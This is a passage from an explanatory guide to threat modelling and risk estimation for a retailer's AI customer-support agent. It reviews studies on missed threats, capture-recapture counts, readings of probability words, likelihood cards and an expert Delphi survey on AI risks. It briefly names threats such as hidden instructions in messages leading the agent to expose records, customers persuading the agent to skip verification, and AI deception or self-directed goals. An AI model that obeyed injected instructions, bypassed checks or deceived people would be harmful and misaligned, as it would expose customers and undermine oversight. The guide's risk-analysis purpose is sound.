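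The teams missed most of the threats even though they had the catalogue. The researchers found no particular threats that teams consistently forgot. They thought the sheer number of threats had overwhelmed people, especially in the categories of information disclosure and denial of service. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more. The students rated finding threats as normal in difficulty and, as far as the researchers could tell, didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated it as harder tended to find more valid threats. Ten teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, but these results, like the fault-tree results, suggest that a group's confidence in its list is weak evidence that the list is complete.

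Actual coverage may have been lower still, because the researchers counted a threat as valid only if it matched an entry in the catalogue. If a team had identified a real threat that Microsoft had left out, it would have counted as a mistake. The study measures how much of STRIDE's catalogue students find, so it can't measure what STRIDE omits.

A test of ThreatFinderAI, a threat-modelling tool for AI systems, has a similar limitation. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool, which lets people draw the architecture of an AI system and then suggests threats from published catalogues of attacks. Four experts, two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, first listed 44 threats to a platform for sharing clinical data. Seven people with no declared knowledge of cybersecurity then analysed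 the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, had found all the relevant threats.

That is impressive for beginners, but the paper's summary overstates the result by describing participants in general as having identified all potential threats, when three of the seven didn't. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the tool already contained 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list. Participants had to recognise relevant threats among its suggestions, without having to think of any themselves. The tool may have included everything the experts found partly because both drew on the same sort of material, industry reports and academic papers.

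von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the experts' list complete. For the retailer, an outside expert's list would still be useful. If the expert names ten threats and the team had only four of them, the team certainly has gaps. If it had all ten, the expert may simply have learned from the same sources.

### Comparing the list with harms that have happened

Incident records can reveal threats that both developers and experts neglect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 460,000 model cards, the pages where developers describe the AI models they share on Hugging Face. It compared the risks listed on these cards with those in the MIT repository and with real harms in the AI Incident Database.

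*RiskRAG* (2025) reports that about 86% of model cards mention no risks, and that only 2,672 of the roughly 64,000 risk sections were unique. Developers had apparently copied much of the rest. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* drew 37,401 mentions of risk from these sections, which the researchers reduced to 2,863 by removing duplicates and sorting them.

Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and safety, while researchers paid more attention to wider effects on society. Neither group said much about fraud and manipulation, which are common among the recorded incidents. If developers had checked their lists only against the researchers', they would have found many social harms to add but might have concluded that fraud was a minor concern.

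The study compares broad categories across hundreds of thousands of models, so it can't be used to estimate what share of threats any one team would miss. Someone who publishes a general text model may also not foresee that a retailer will let it issue refunds. But fraud is an obvious category for the retailer to check again. The team has thought of customers who cheat the company, but not of criminals who set up a copy of the agent to collect customers' card numbers.

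Incident records also have gaps, because companies may not disclose their failures and a new kind of product has no record yet. Complaints made to the support desk would usefully supplement the public records, since the agent will take over the desk's conversations.

### Estimating how many threats are missing

Capture-recapture, a method from biology, can estimate how many threats are still missing, which none of these comparisons does. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 60% of all the fish. Software engineers use the same reasoning in inspections, where several people separately search the same document for faults.

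Suppose the retailer splits its team into two subgroups, which list threats without talking to each other. Subgroup A finds 12 threats and subgroup B finds 10, of which 6 are on both lists. A has found 6 of B's 10 threats, so its coverage is probably about 60%. If its 12 threats are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

> Estimated total = (threats A found × threats B found) / threats both found = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

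The two lists together contain 16 different threats (12 + 10 − 6). That is 80% of the estimated total of 20, so an estimated four are missing.

With numbers this small, one decision about what counts as the same threat can change the estimate considerably. If the lawyer decides that one of the six shared threats is really two different ones, the overlap falls to five and the estimated total rises to 24. The team would then have found 17 threats and be missing about seven.

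A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes that the subgroups search independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 40 relevant threats, and both subgroups use a deck that covers only 20 of them:

| | Covered by the deck | Not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant threats | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by A | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Found by B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
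| Found by both | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The formula still gives 20, which is a good estimate of how many threats the deck covers but only half of the 40 that exist. The team has found 16, so it thinks it has missed four threats and found 80% of them, when it has missed 24 and found 40%.

Shared training causes a milder form of the same error. People who have taken the same course will find the same threats obvious and overlook the same obscure ones. Suppose each subgroup has an 80% chance of finding each of 10 obvious threats and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 obscure ones. Each subgroup will find about 11 threats (8 obvious and 3 obscure), and about 6.7 will be on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18, though the true total is again 40.

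This happens whenever both subgroups find the same threats easy. If each subgroup has the same probability *p* of finding a given threat, and *p* varies from threat to threat, the estimate will come out near

> (sum of all the *p*)² / (sum of all the *p*²)

This estimate equals the true number of threats only if *p* is the same for all of them. The more *p* varies, the lower the estimate, because obvious threats produce most of the overlap and a large overlap makes the search look nearly finished.

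The estimate can also be too high. If the two developers and the tester form one subgroup, and the supervisor, the lawyer and the product manager form the other, each may list mainly the threats it knows best. If their lists of 12 and 10 threats share only two, the formula gives 12 × 10 / 2 = 60. The true total may be lower, because the small overlap partly reflects how the team split up.

The retailer should therefore mix the two kinds of expertise in each subgroup and have people write their lists before they confer. If both subgroups use the same deck, it should treat the estimated number of missing threats as a minimum. A low estimate isn't a good reason to stop looking, because if neither subgroup thinks of an agent that refunds too freely, that threat changes none of the three numbers in the formula.

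## Estimating how likely a threat is

The refund developer earlier dismissed the double refund because the code doesn't allow it. The developer now has to express that judgement in a form the other five can compare with their own estimates.

In some workshops, participants don't give numerical estimates. In the exercise *Threat Assessment*, each person puts black dots beside the three threats they consider most likely, and the dots help decide where each threat goes on a grid of risk and impact. The instructions describe the grid as easy to use but "an inaccurate way to assess risks". A threat with six dots might have a probability of 60% or 0.6%, so the team couldn't calculate an expected loss from the result.

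Suppose the supervisor is estimating the probability that the agent discloses a customer's details to an outsider in its first year. She could give the same (invented) estimate in five ways:

| Form | Her answer | What the others still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Unlikely" | What probability she means |
| Band | "Between 3% and 32%" | Where in the band she would put it |
| Frequency | "One in five retailers like us each year" | Which retailers she counts as similar |
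| Single probability | "20%" | How sure she is of the figure |
| Range with stated confidence | "5% to 40%, and I'm 80% sure of that" | Her best guess |

### What people mean by "unlikely"

Most people prefer to express likelihood in words, partly because an exact figure can suggest more precision than they have. But people attach very different numbers to the same word. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives each of its probability words an official meaning. The volunteers estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, some could also open a table of the official meanings, and others saw a numerical range beside the word in each sentence.

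| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, no number in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no number, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The sentences may have caused some of the confusion. The researchers had swapped words in four of them so that each term was used equally often, which produced double negatives such as heat waves being "very unlikely" to "not continue to become more frequent". But the pattern isn't limited to those sentences or to Americans. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study, with almost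 11,000 responses in 17 languages, in which people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

Context also changes the numbers people assign to these phrases. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several studies and puts "unlikely" at about 20% and "very unlikely" at about 12%, well below the readings of the climate sentences. "Possible" is less precise, because people split between readings near zero and readings near 50%, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). In an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, which Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, "realistic possibility", which British officials use to mean 40–50%, had the most varied readings.

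Suppose the supervisor and the refund developer both call the disclosure "unlikely", and the team records only that word, but she means 20% and he means 2%. If a disclosure would cost $200,000, her expected loss is $40,000 a year and his is $4,000. A filter that checks the agent's replies would cost $10,000 a year, and they agree that it would halve the risk. The filter would save $20,000 a year by her estimate, so she thinks it is worth buying, but only $2,000 by his, so he doesn't. They will disagree about the filter without knowing why. Conversely, if the tester also means 20% but calls it "quite possible", the tester and the supervisor may argue at length even though their estimates are the same.

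A team that wants to keep using words for likelihood should put the numerical range beside the word every time. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this with 924 people, using the official meanings from American intelligence reports. When the range appeared in brackets after the word, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% when they had no guidance. Putting the ranges in a table or a pop-up didn't help much, presumably because few people look things up while reading. The team also has to choose which ranges to use, since "very unlikely" means 5–20% in those reports and under 10% in the IPCC's.

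Putting the number before the word may help. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". People who read the word first tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range. When the number came first, answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one.

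Readers can also misinterpret probability words in text written by a chatbot. A language model might use "likely" to mean 80% where a human reader assumes about 65%, according to Fortune (2026). If the team has a model draft its risk report, the team should ask for numbers there too.

### Numbers for rare events

Numbers are unambiguous and the team can calculate with them, but they aren't necessarily accurate. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that the probabilities people give by intuition are poorly calibrated and overconfident. People also often round them. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of the percentages were multiples of 10, and one participant in five rounded every answer. Rounding does little harm to an estimate of around 60%, but it turns a probability below 10% into either zero or 10%.

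Many serious threats have likelihoods in the bottom tenth of the scale, where small distances matter a lot. Participants in the 2009 climate experiment answered with a slider 11.5 centimetres long, on which 0.1% and 1% are only about a millimetre apart, though 1% is ten times as likely.

Asking for odds, such as "one in 1,000", makes small probabilities easier to express, but changing the format can change the answer enormously. In a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. A follow-up survey gave people examples of low probabilities and asked for odds instead, and the median fell to about one in 15 million. The examples may have caused much of that fall by anchoring people on small numbers, an effect covered later. In a discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute said the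 size of the effect had surprised the organisers, but expected it to be smaller among experts and practised forecasters. The retailer's team should at least use one format for all its threats, because otherwise a difference between two estimates may come only from the way the team asked.

For events that happen often, a count is better than a probability. The retailer expects 500 false refund claims a year, so the probability of at least one is practically 100%, which is uninformative. A count is also easy to check, because the retailer should see about 42 false claims in a month.

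A single figure, in any format, also doesn't show how much the person knows. The supervisor might say 20% after years of taking such calls, while the tester says 20% only because the form required a number. A range would show this difference, but it isn't obvious what a range describes for a one-off event. It helps to ask about a group: "Of 100 retailers using this agent with these safeguards, how many would have a disclosure in the first year?" The supervisor can then say she is 80% sure the number is between 5 and 40. People tend to make such ranges too narrow. The IDEA procedure, described later, has a question format meant to reduce this.

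A team that can't distinguish a 4% likelihood from a 6% one could instead ask whether the likelihood is closest to 10%, 1% or 0.1%. These order-of-magnitude bands are rough, but they would have exposed the disagreement between the supervisor and the developer, whose estimates of 20% and 2% belong in different bands.

### Story cards with a likelihood on them

Weir, Dyson and Prince (2023), in *A Lot Less Likely Than I Thought*, put bands like these on cards. They wanted to help small companies that make health software focus on the most important security problems, but found very little public data on how likely those problems were, so they worked out their own figures. Each card has a named story, its likelihood in words and as a density of dots in the margin, and an open question about the team's system.

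| Label | Companies affected each year | Some of the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 10% | Misdirected communication, shared login, random ransomware |
| Infrequent | 1% | Targeted ransomware, leaked encryption keys, disgruntled employee |
| Rare | 0.1% | Denial-of-service malware, professional fraudsters |

Without figures, the labels would have misled people. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of earlier studies, found that people on average took "rare" to mean a 10% risk, a hundred times the figure on these cards.

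The likelihoods came mainly from two British sources. One was the government's 2022 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, with over 400 interviews at randomly selected health companies. The other was the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which publishes figures on the incidents that companies must report to it by law. The calculation is easiest to follow for one story with invented numbers:

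1. **Survey.** Suppose 12% of health companies lost money in a year to one type of incident, and three stories belong to that type. The researchers assumed that the stories were equally likely and covered everything in the type, so each gets 4%.
2. **Regulator.** Suppose the regulator recorded 20 incidents in a category with two stories, which gives each story 10. According to the survey, only about 2% of organisations with losses had reported an incident to the regulator, so 10 reports represent about 500 incidents. Among 50,000 health companies, that is 1% a year.
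3. **Combination.** The researchers took the geometric mean of the two figures: √(4% × 1%) = 2%. For incidents that involved no crime, they had only the regulator's figure.
4. **Rounding.** They rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, which turns 2% into 1%.

On that scale, the boundary between 1% and 10% is about 3.2%, so a card marked 10% can represent anything from 3.2% to 32%. Stories with calculated likelihoods of 4% and 30% would get the same figure, while stories at 3% and 3.5% would appear to differ tenfold. Weir and colleagues chose such coarse rounding because they expected large differences between companies and didn't want to suggest more precision than they had.

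A session lasted two to three hours. The team first spent about half an hour agreeing what size of loss counted as low, medium or high for its project. It then spent one to two hours going through the cards. People wrote down similar risks to their own system before discussing them, and the team added the risks it accepted to a shared document, with a level of impact for each. Finally, the team spent half an hour discussing how to make the exercise part of its normal work. The cards supplied the likelihoods, so the teams mostly judged whether a risk applied and how bad it would be.

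### Six trials and a misunderstanding

The researchers ran two workshops, revised the materials, and ran four more. The six groups had 26 participants in total, and the researchers received 19 survey responses. The groups came from two start-ups, a university team, a small supplier to the National Health Service (NHS) and two public workshops. One start-up sent only its founder, so two postgraduate students acted as the rest of the team.

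In the first two workshops, the cards gave likelihoods in the form "once in N years". One participant, apparently joking, treated "once in 500 years" as a kind of guarantee, saying that if "I get attacked on the year 499, I know who to complain to". Flood experts know this misunderstanding well. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year, yet many people expect one flood followed by a century of safety. According to an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026), the public hears "schedules" when engineers give probabilities. The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* reports on research whose authors thought that the term for such intervals, "return period", "almost invites this misinterpretation".

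Weir and colleagues changed the wording to "one in every N companies in a year". Readers can't easily mistake this for a schedule, and it specifies the unit and the period. Weir and colleagues didn't test the new wording against the old one, so the case for it rests on common sense and the experience with floods.

Most survey respondents said they had discovered something new and found the method easy to apply. One founder hadn't considered "probably 90 percent" of the threats on the cards. The paper takes its title from a participant's comment that the actual rate of risk was much lower than they had imagined. The final stage was less successful, as most groups did not commit to using the method again.

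A senior person can also dominate the discussion, as happened in one workshop. Its three participants were the founder of a mental-health start-up, the leader of the outsourced team building the app, and an interface specialist. The founder, who was also the product owner, led the discussion of the cards. The developers held back, so the group didn't fully explore some technical questions that the developers understood. The researchers had expected that bringing product owners and developers together would help. After the earlier workshops, they had also begun encouraging people to take turns reading the cards aloud, but people can do that without disagreeing with a senior person. An outside contractor may have had a further reason to keep quiet. This was only one group of three people, so it can't show how common the problem is.

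### How far to trust the likelihoods

Each step of the calculation could put a card in the wrong band. Two researchers separately sorted the stories into the regulator's categories, and their initial agreement was only 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If they would have agreed on 20% of the stories by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agreed on 60%. A story in the wrong category gets a likelihood based on the wrong incidents.

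Assuming that all stories of one type are equally likely could distort the estimates as much. In the invented example, 12% of companies lost money to a type with three stories. Equal shares of 4% would each round to 10%. If the true figures were 11%, 0.5% and 0.5%, two of the three should have been 1%. The method also divides the whole 12% among the stories on the cards, leaving nothing for incidents without a card. People overlooked the same kind of omission in the pruned fault trees.

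The reporting rate also has a large effect. The researchers applied the rate of about 2% to every category, though companies probably report some kinds of incident much more readily than others. If they actually report 20% of one kind, the likelihood estimated from the regulator's data is ten times too high.

Weir and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call the calculations "doubtful" in their list of limitations. They also expect the survey answers to be too favourable, because the workshops were free and the researchers were in the room while people answered. There was no control group, so nobody knows whether teams would have done as well with the same stories and no likelihoods, or with an ordinary discussion. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of the teams' assessments, which they say they have no way to verify. They describe their result as an existence proof that a workshop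 can teach small companies a simple form of risk assessment. That description seems right, because the trials show that teams can use cards with likelihoods, but not that the likelihoods are correct or lead to better decisions.

### Adjusting a base rate to the team's own system

The figure on a card is a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in a comparable group. Here the group is British health companies, including some with good security and some with almost none. Two of the trial groups had already been through the NHS's compliance checks, and they dismissed many of the risks because they trusted their existing controls. Nobody tested those controls, so the study can't establish whether these groups were safer than average, as they believed, or overconfident.

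Weir and colleagues think that likelihoods rounded to a power of ten would differ little between industries. That is plausible for ransomware, but less so for an AI agent that holds a million conversations a year. Suppose the retailer's team still starts from the "misdirected communication" card, at 10% a year, or about 0.1 incidents per company per year. The team lists how its question differs from the card and agrees on a multiplier for each difference. The multipliers in this example are invented.

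| Difference | Reason | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, not a whole company | The card also covers email, post and phone calls | 0.5 |
| Any disclosure, not only costly ones | The card's figure counts only incidents that caused a loss | 2 |
| Volume | The agent has far more conversations than a small health company | 10 |
| One-time code | It stops most strangers before a record opens | 0.1 |
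| Language model | It could confuse two customers or obey instructions hidden in a message | 2 |

> 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 × 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 disclosures a year

If disclosures happen independently, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The team must estimate severity for the same event, so that estimate now has to include disclosures that cause no loss.

The result is imprecise because the card's 10% could represent anything from 3.2% to 32%. With the same multipliers, that range gives estimates from about 6% to 53%. The estimate depends even more on how the code works. If the software lets each code unlock only one customer's record, the multiplier might be 0.02 and the answer 4%. If the agent decides whether someone has entered the code, a customer may be able to persuade it to grant access without one, and a multiplier of 0.5 would give 63%. The developers can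 find out in an afternoon which is true, and that would improve the estimate more than further discussion of the other four rows.

With five multipliers, a team can also reach almost any answer it wants. Each person should therefore write down their multipliers and reasons before anyone works out the product.

A closer reference group would need fewer adjustments. Suppose the support desk, which has handled about a million conversations a year, recorded three disclosures to the wrong person in the past five years, or 0.6 a year. Only the code and the language model need multipliers, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.12 a year, or about an 11% chance of at least one a year. This may be too low, because the desk's log includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. The two estimates also use the same guesses about the code and the model, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be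 if they were independent.

For some threats, the team has no comparable cases to start from. No card or log records how often an agent learns to give refunds too freely. A base rate for human staff wouldn't help much, since they don't learn the way the agent does. The team could test the agent on several hundred made-up refund requests before launch, or split the scenario into stages and estimate each one, as researchers do for AI misuse.

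## Estimating how severe the harm would be

The retailer's team put the chance of a disclosure to an outsider at about 18% in the first year. That disclosure could involve anywhere from one record to all 400,000, so a distribution (a set of possible sizes of harm, each with its own probability) describes its severity better than a single figure such as the team's original $200,000.

### Spreading 100 points over five levels

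An expert can record such a distribution by dividing harm into levels and spreading 100 points over them, with each point standing for a probability of 1%. Suppose the privacy lawyer does this for two of the team's threats, assuming in each case that the incident has happened. She can imagine 100 retailers with the same kind of incident and estimate how many would end up at each level. The numbers here are invented.

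| Level | Cost of the incident | Typical cost | Agent accuses an honest customer of fraud | Hidden instructions expose other people's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | $300 | 20 | 55 |
| 2 | $1,000–$10,000 | $3,000 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | $10,000–$100,000 | $30,000 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | $100,000–$1 million | $300,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | Over $1 million | $3 million | 0 | 10 |

She thinks most attacks with hidden instructions would expose a record or two before somebody noticed, but that a few would go on for weeks. To get the mean severity, she multiplies each level by its share of the points and adds up the results:

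> Accusation: (0.20 × 1) + (0.60 × 2) + (0.20 × 3) = 2.0
>
> Exposed records: (0.55 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.05 × 3) + (0.10 × 4) + (0.10 × 5) = 2.0

The means are equal, yet she gives the exposed records a 10% chance of costing over a million dollars and the accusation no chance. Averaging the typical costs instead of the level numbers gives about $7,900 for the accusation and about $332,000 for the exposed records. The mean level doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every step between levels as the same size. Going from level 1 to level 2 adds $2,700 to the typical cost, while going from level 4 to level 5 adds $2.7 million.

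Averaging in dollars also has a weakness, because level 5 has no upper limit. Of the $332,000 average, $300,000 comes from the lawyer's guess that a level 5 incident typically costs $3 million. If she had guessed $20 million, the average would be about $2 million. The team should therefore record the probability of level 5 separately, whichever average it uses.

### 272 experts and 24 kinds of AI risk

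Saeri and colleagues, at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, used the same format to estimate worldwide harm from AI. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of those who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

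Each expert estimated severity only for the kinds of risk they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each rater spread 100 points over five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to describe the harm it would do in the next five years. They did this for both of the study's scenarios, "business as usual" (existing practices continue) and "pragmatic mitigations".

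Unlike the privacy lawyer, these experts didn't assume that anything had gone wrong. They could put their points on "negligible" if they expected little or no harm. Their points for "catastrophic", the top level, therefore combine likelihood and severity, and show the probability they gave to harm reaching that level by late 2030.

The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants histograms of the group's answers and the experts' anonymous comments, with summaries. The text of the paper and its supplements gives no figure for how much the severity estimates changed. One expert reported changing their scores for competitive dynamics after reading the comments, and another kept their earlier judgement on environmental harm. The survey form filled in participants' previous answers, which saved time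 but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
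| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the AI's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that developers or states release unsafe systems while racing each other.

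Three of the risks have the same mean severity, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were more likely than competitive dynamics to cause a catastrophe. The retailer's two threats differ in the same way, but the difference here is smaller and the intervals overlap.

In the business-as-usual scenario, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The biggest falls were mostly among the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues point out that those risks had more room to fall, so a large fall doesn't show that a risk is easier to reduce.

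The researchers also asked all the experts, whatever their speciality, to pick the three risks that worried them most, which produced a rather different ranking. Overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with twentieth by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may stand out more to them, or that people may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

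### Three ways to misread the percentages

The intervals in the table show how much the mean might change if the researchers had drawn a different set of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that such experts, as a group, worry too much or too little. The count of 18 is slightly uncertain even as a measure of expert opinion. The interval for false information, for example, extends below 10%, so another panel might have put that risk below the threshold.

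Experts could divide their points among several severity levels, so a mean of 21.5% for catastrophe is not the share of experts who predicted one. The project's own web page, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, could mislead readers on this point because it describes its bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". The same mean could arise if every expert gave catastrophe about 21 points, or if a fifth of them thought it almost certain and the rest thought it almost impossible.

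Real panels fall between these extremes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) studied forecasts about AI progress from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. In the Delphi study, the experts disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe.

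The 24 percentages can't be combined into a total because the categories overlap, and the researchers warned against doing so in a statement carried by GlobeNewswire (2026). One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm because it leads to other harms, especially racing between developers. A single disaster could therefore count under governance failure, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities. This means the risks can't be treated as independent, as they would have to be for 18 risks with a 10% chance each to give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The figures do imply a minimum, because the chance of any AI catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance of one from dangerous capabilities alone.

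### What counts as catastrophic

To make unlike harms comparable, Saeri and colleagues gave the experts a severity rubric, a table that defines each level for each kind of harm. It covers ten kinds: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Four of the columns show how it works:

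| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
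| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a societal collapse of privacy | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The harms in each row count as roughly equal, but some of the pairs are hard to accept. The theft of the retailer's 400,000 customer records would be "substantial", the same level as an accident that kills 50 people. If the retailer had 1.1 million customers, the theft would be "severe", the same as a disaster that kills half a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across columns, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to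 one million.

The "catastrophic" thresholds for money and deaths don't match well either. They pair a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of forecasts by language models, equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to $2.2 trillion, so a much smaller financial loss can make a risk "catastrophic" on the Delphi scale. Some of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities may come from financial or political harm, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of a million deaths. The experts gave one distribution for all ten kinds of harm together, so the kinds can't be separated.

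The financial threshold for a catastrophe was originally even lower, at $10 billion. Six people tried the survey before the main study, thinking aloud as they worked, and objected that this was too little. Some estimates already put annual damage from cybercrime above that amount. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. One expert asked which level to use for such losses. The researchers had considered adding a sixth level but thought it would make the task harder without adding much precision.

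The gap matters less than the ambiguity about whether the $100 billion has to come from one event. Several comments give the threshold for catastrophe as $20 billion a year, presumably $100 billion divided by five years. On that reading, ordinary crime comes close to the threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five such years would total nearly $105 billion, though only the part due to AI should count, and experts could reasonably disagree about how large that part is.

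The experts also had to decide what to compare the harm with. One asked whether to estimate the total harm or only what AI adds to a world without it. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the $100 billion loss would be catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by study co-author Slattery (2026), drew a similar comment from a reader, who asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered every source of risk. If they hardly changed, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed.

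At the other end of the scale, the two lowest levels were of little use for some risks. A single death anywhere in the world in five years is enough for harm to count as "substantial". One expert gave "minor" harm no points for competitive dynamics, because reports had already linked chatbots to suicides. If many experts reasoned this way, they were effectively choosing among three levels, which may help explain why the five highest mean severities are within 0.05 of each other.

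The rubric had no column that fit one of the 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems. Experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights, and several said their answers reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

The retailer's team has an easier job, because it judges one product and can write its own rubric. It should decide whether a level refers to one incident or a year's total, and whether to subtract the mistakes that human staff would have made. It could also spread 100 points separately for money and for people harmed, because a disclosure like the one in the support supervisor's case of the violent former partner might cost the retailer very little but could lead to the customer's death.

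### Why forecasters give much lower figures

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts gives an AI catastrophe a far lower probability. The institute reports that the panel's median estimate in May and June 2026 was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times the panel's 2030 estimate, even though it covers only one of 24 risks and the panel's figure covers AI as a whole.

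The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, also produced low estimates. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions). Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, says the tournament had four stages and gave participants incentives to be accurate. Saeri and colleagues report that this tournament and another of the institute's projects gave probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35%.

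Much of the difference could come from what each group was estimating:

| Question | Who answered | What counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities | AI risk specialists | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm, by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting panel, AI catastrophe | AI experts | Deaths of over 10% of the world's people, by 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
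| Forecasting panel, major harm event | AI experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% (median) |

The forecasting panel's definition of a catastrophe requires the deaths of 10% of the world's people, or about 800 million, which is some 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold. Unlike the Delphi study's definition, the panel's cannot be met by financial or political harm alone.

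In their third answer, the panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if one does happen, would come by 2031. That implies a probability of about 16% by then (0.62 × 0.25), although multiplying two medians gives only a rough figure. The same panel therefore gives about 16% or 0.3% for almost the same period, depending on the definition, a difference of about 50 times. The Delphi definition falls between the two, with the same $100 billion but a much higher number of deaths. Different definitions could explain most of the gap, but nobody can say how much until one panel answers both questions.

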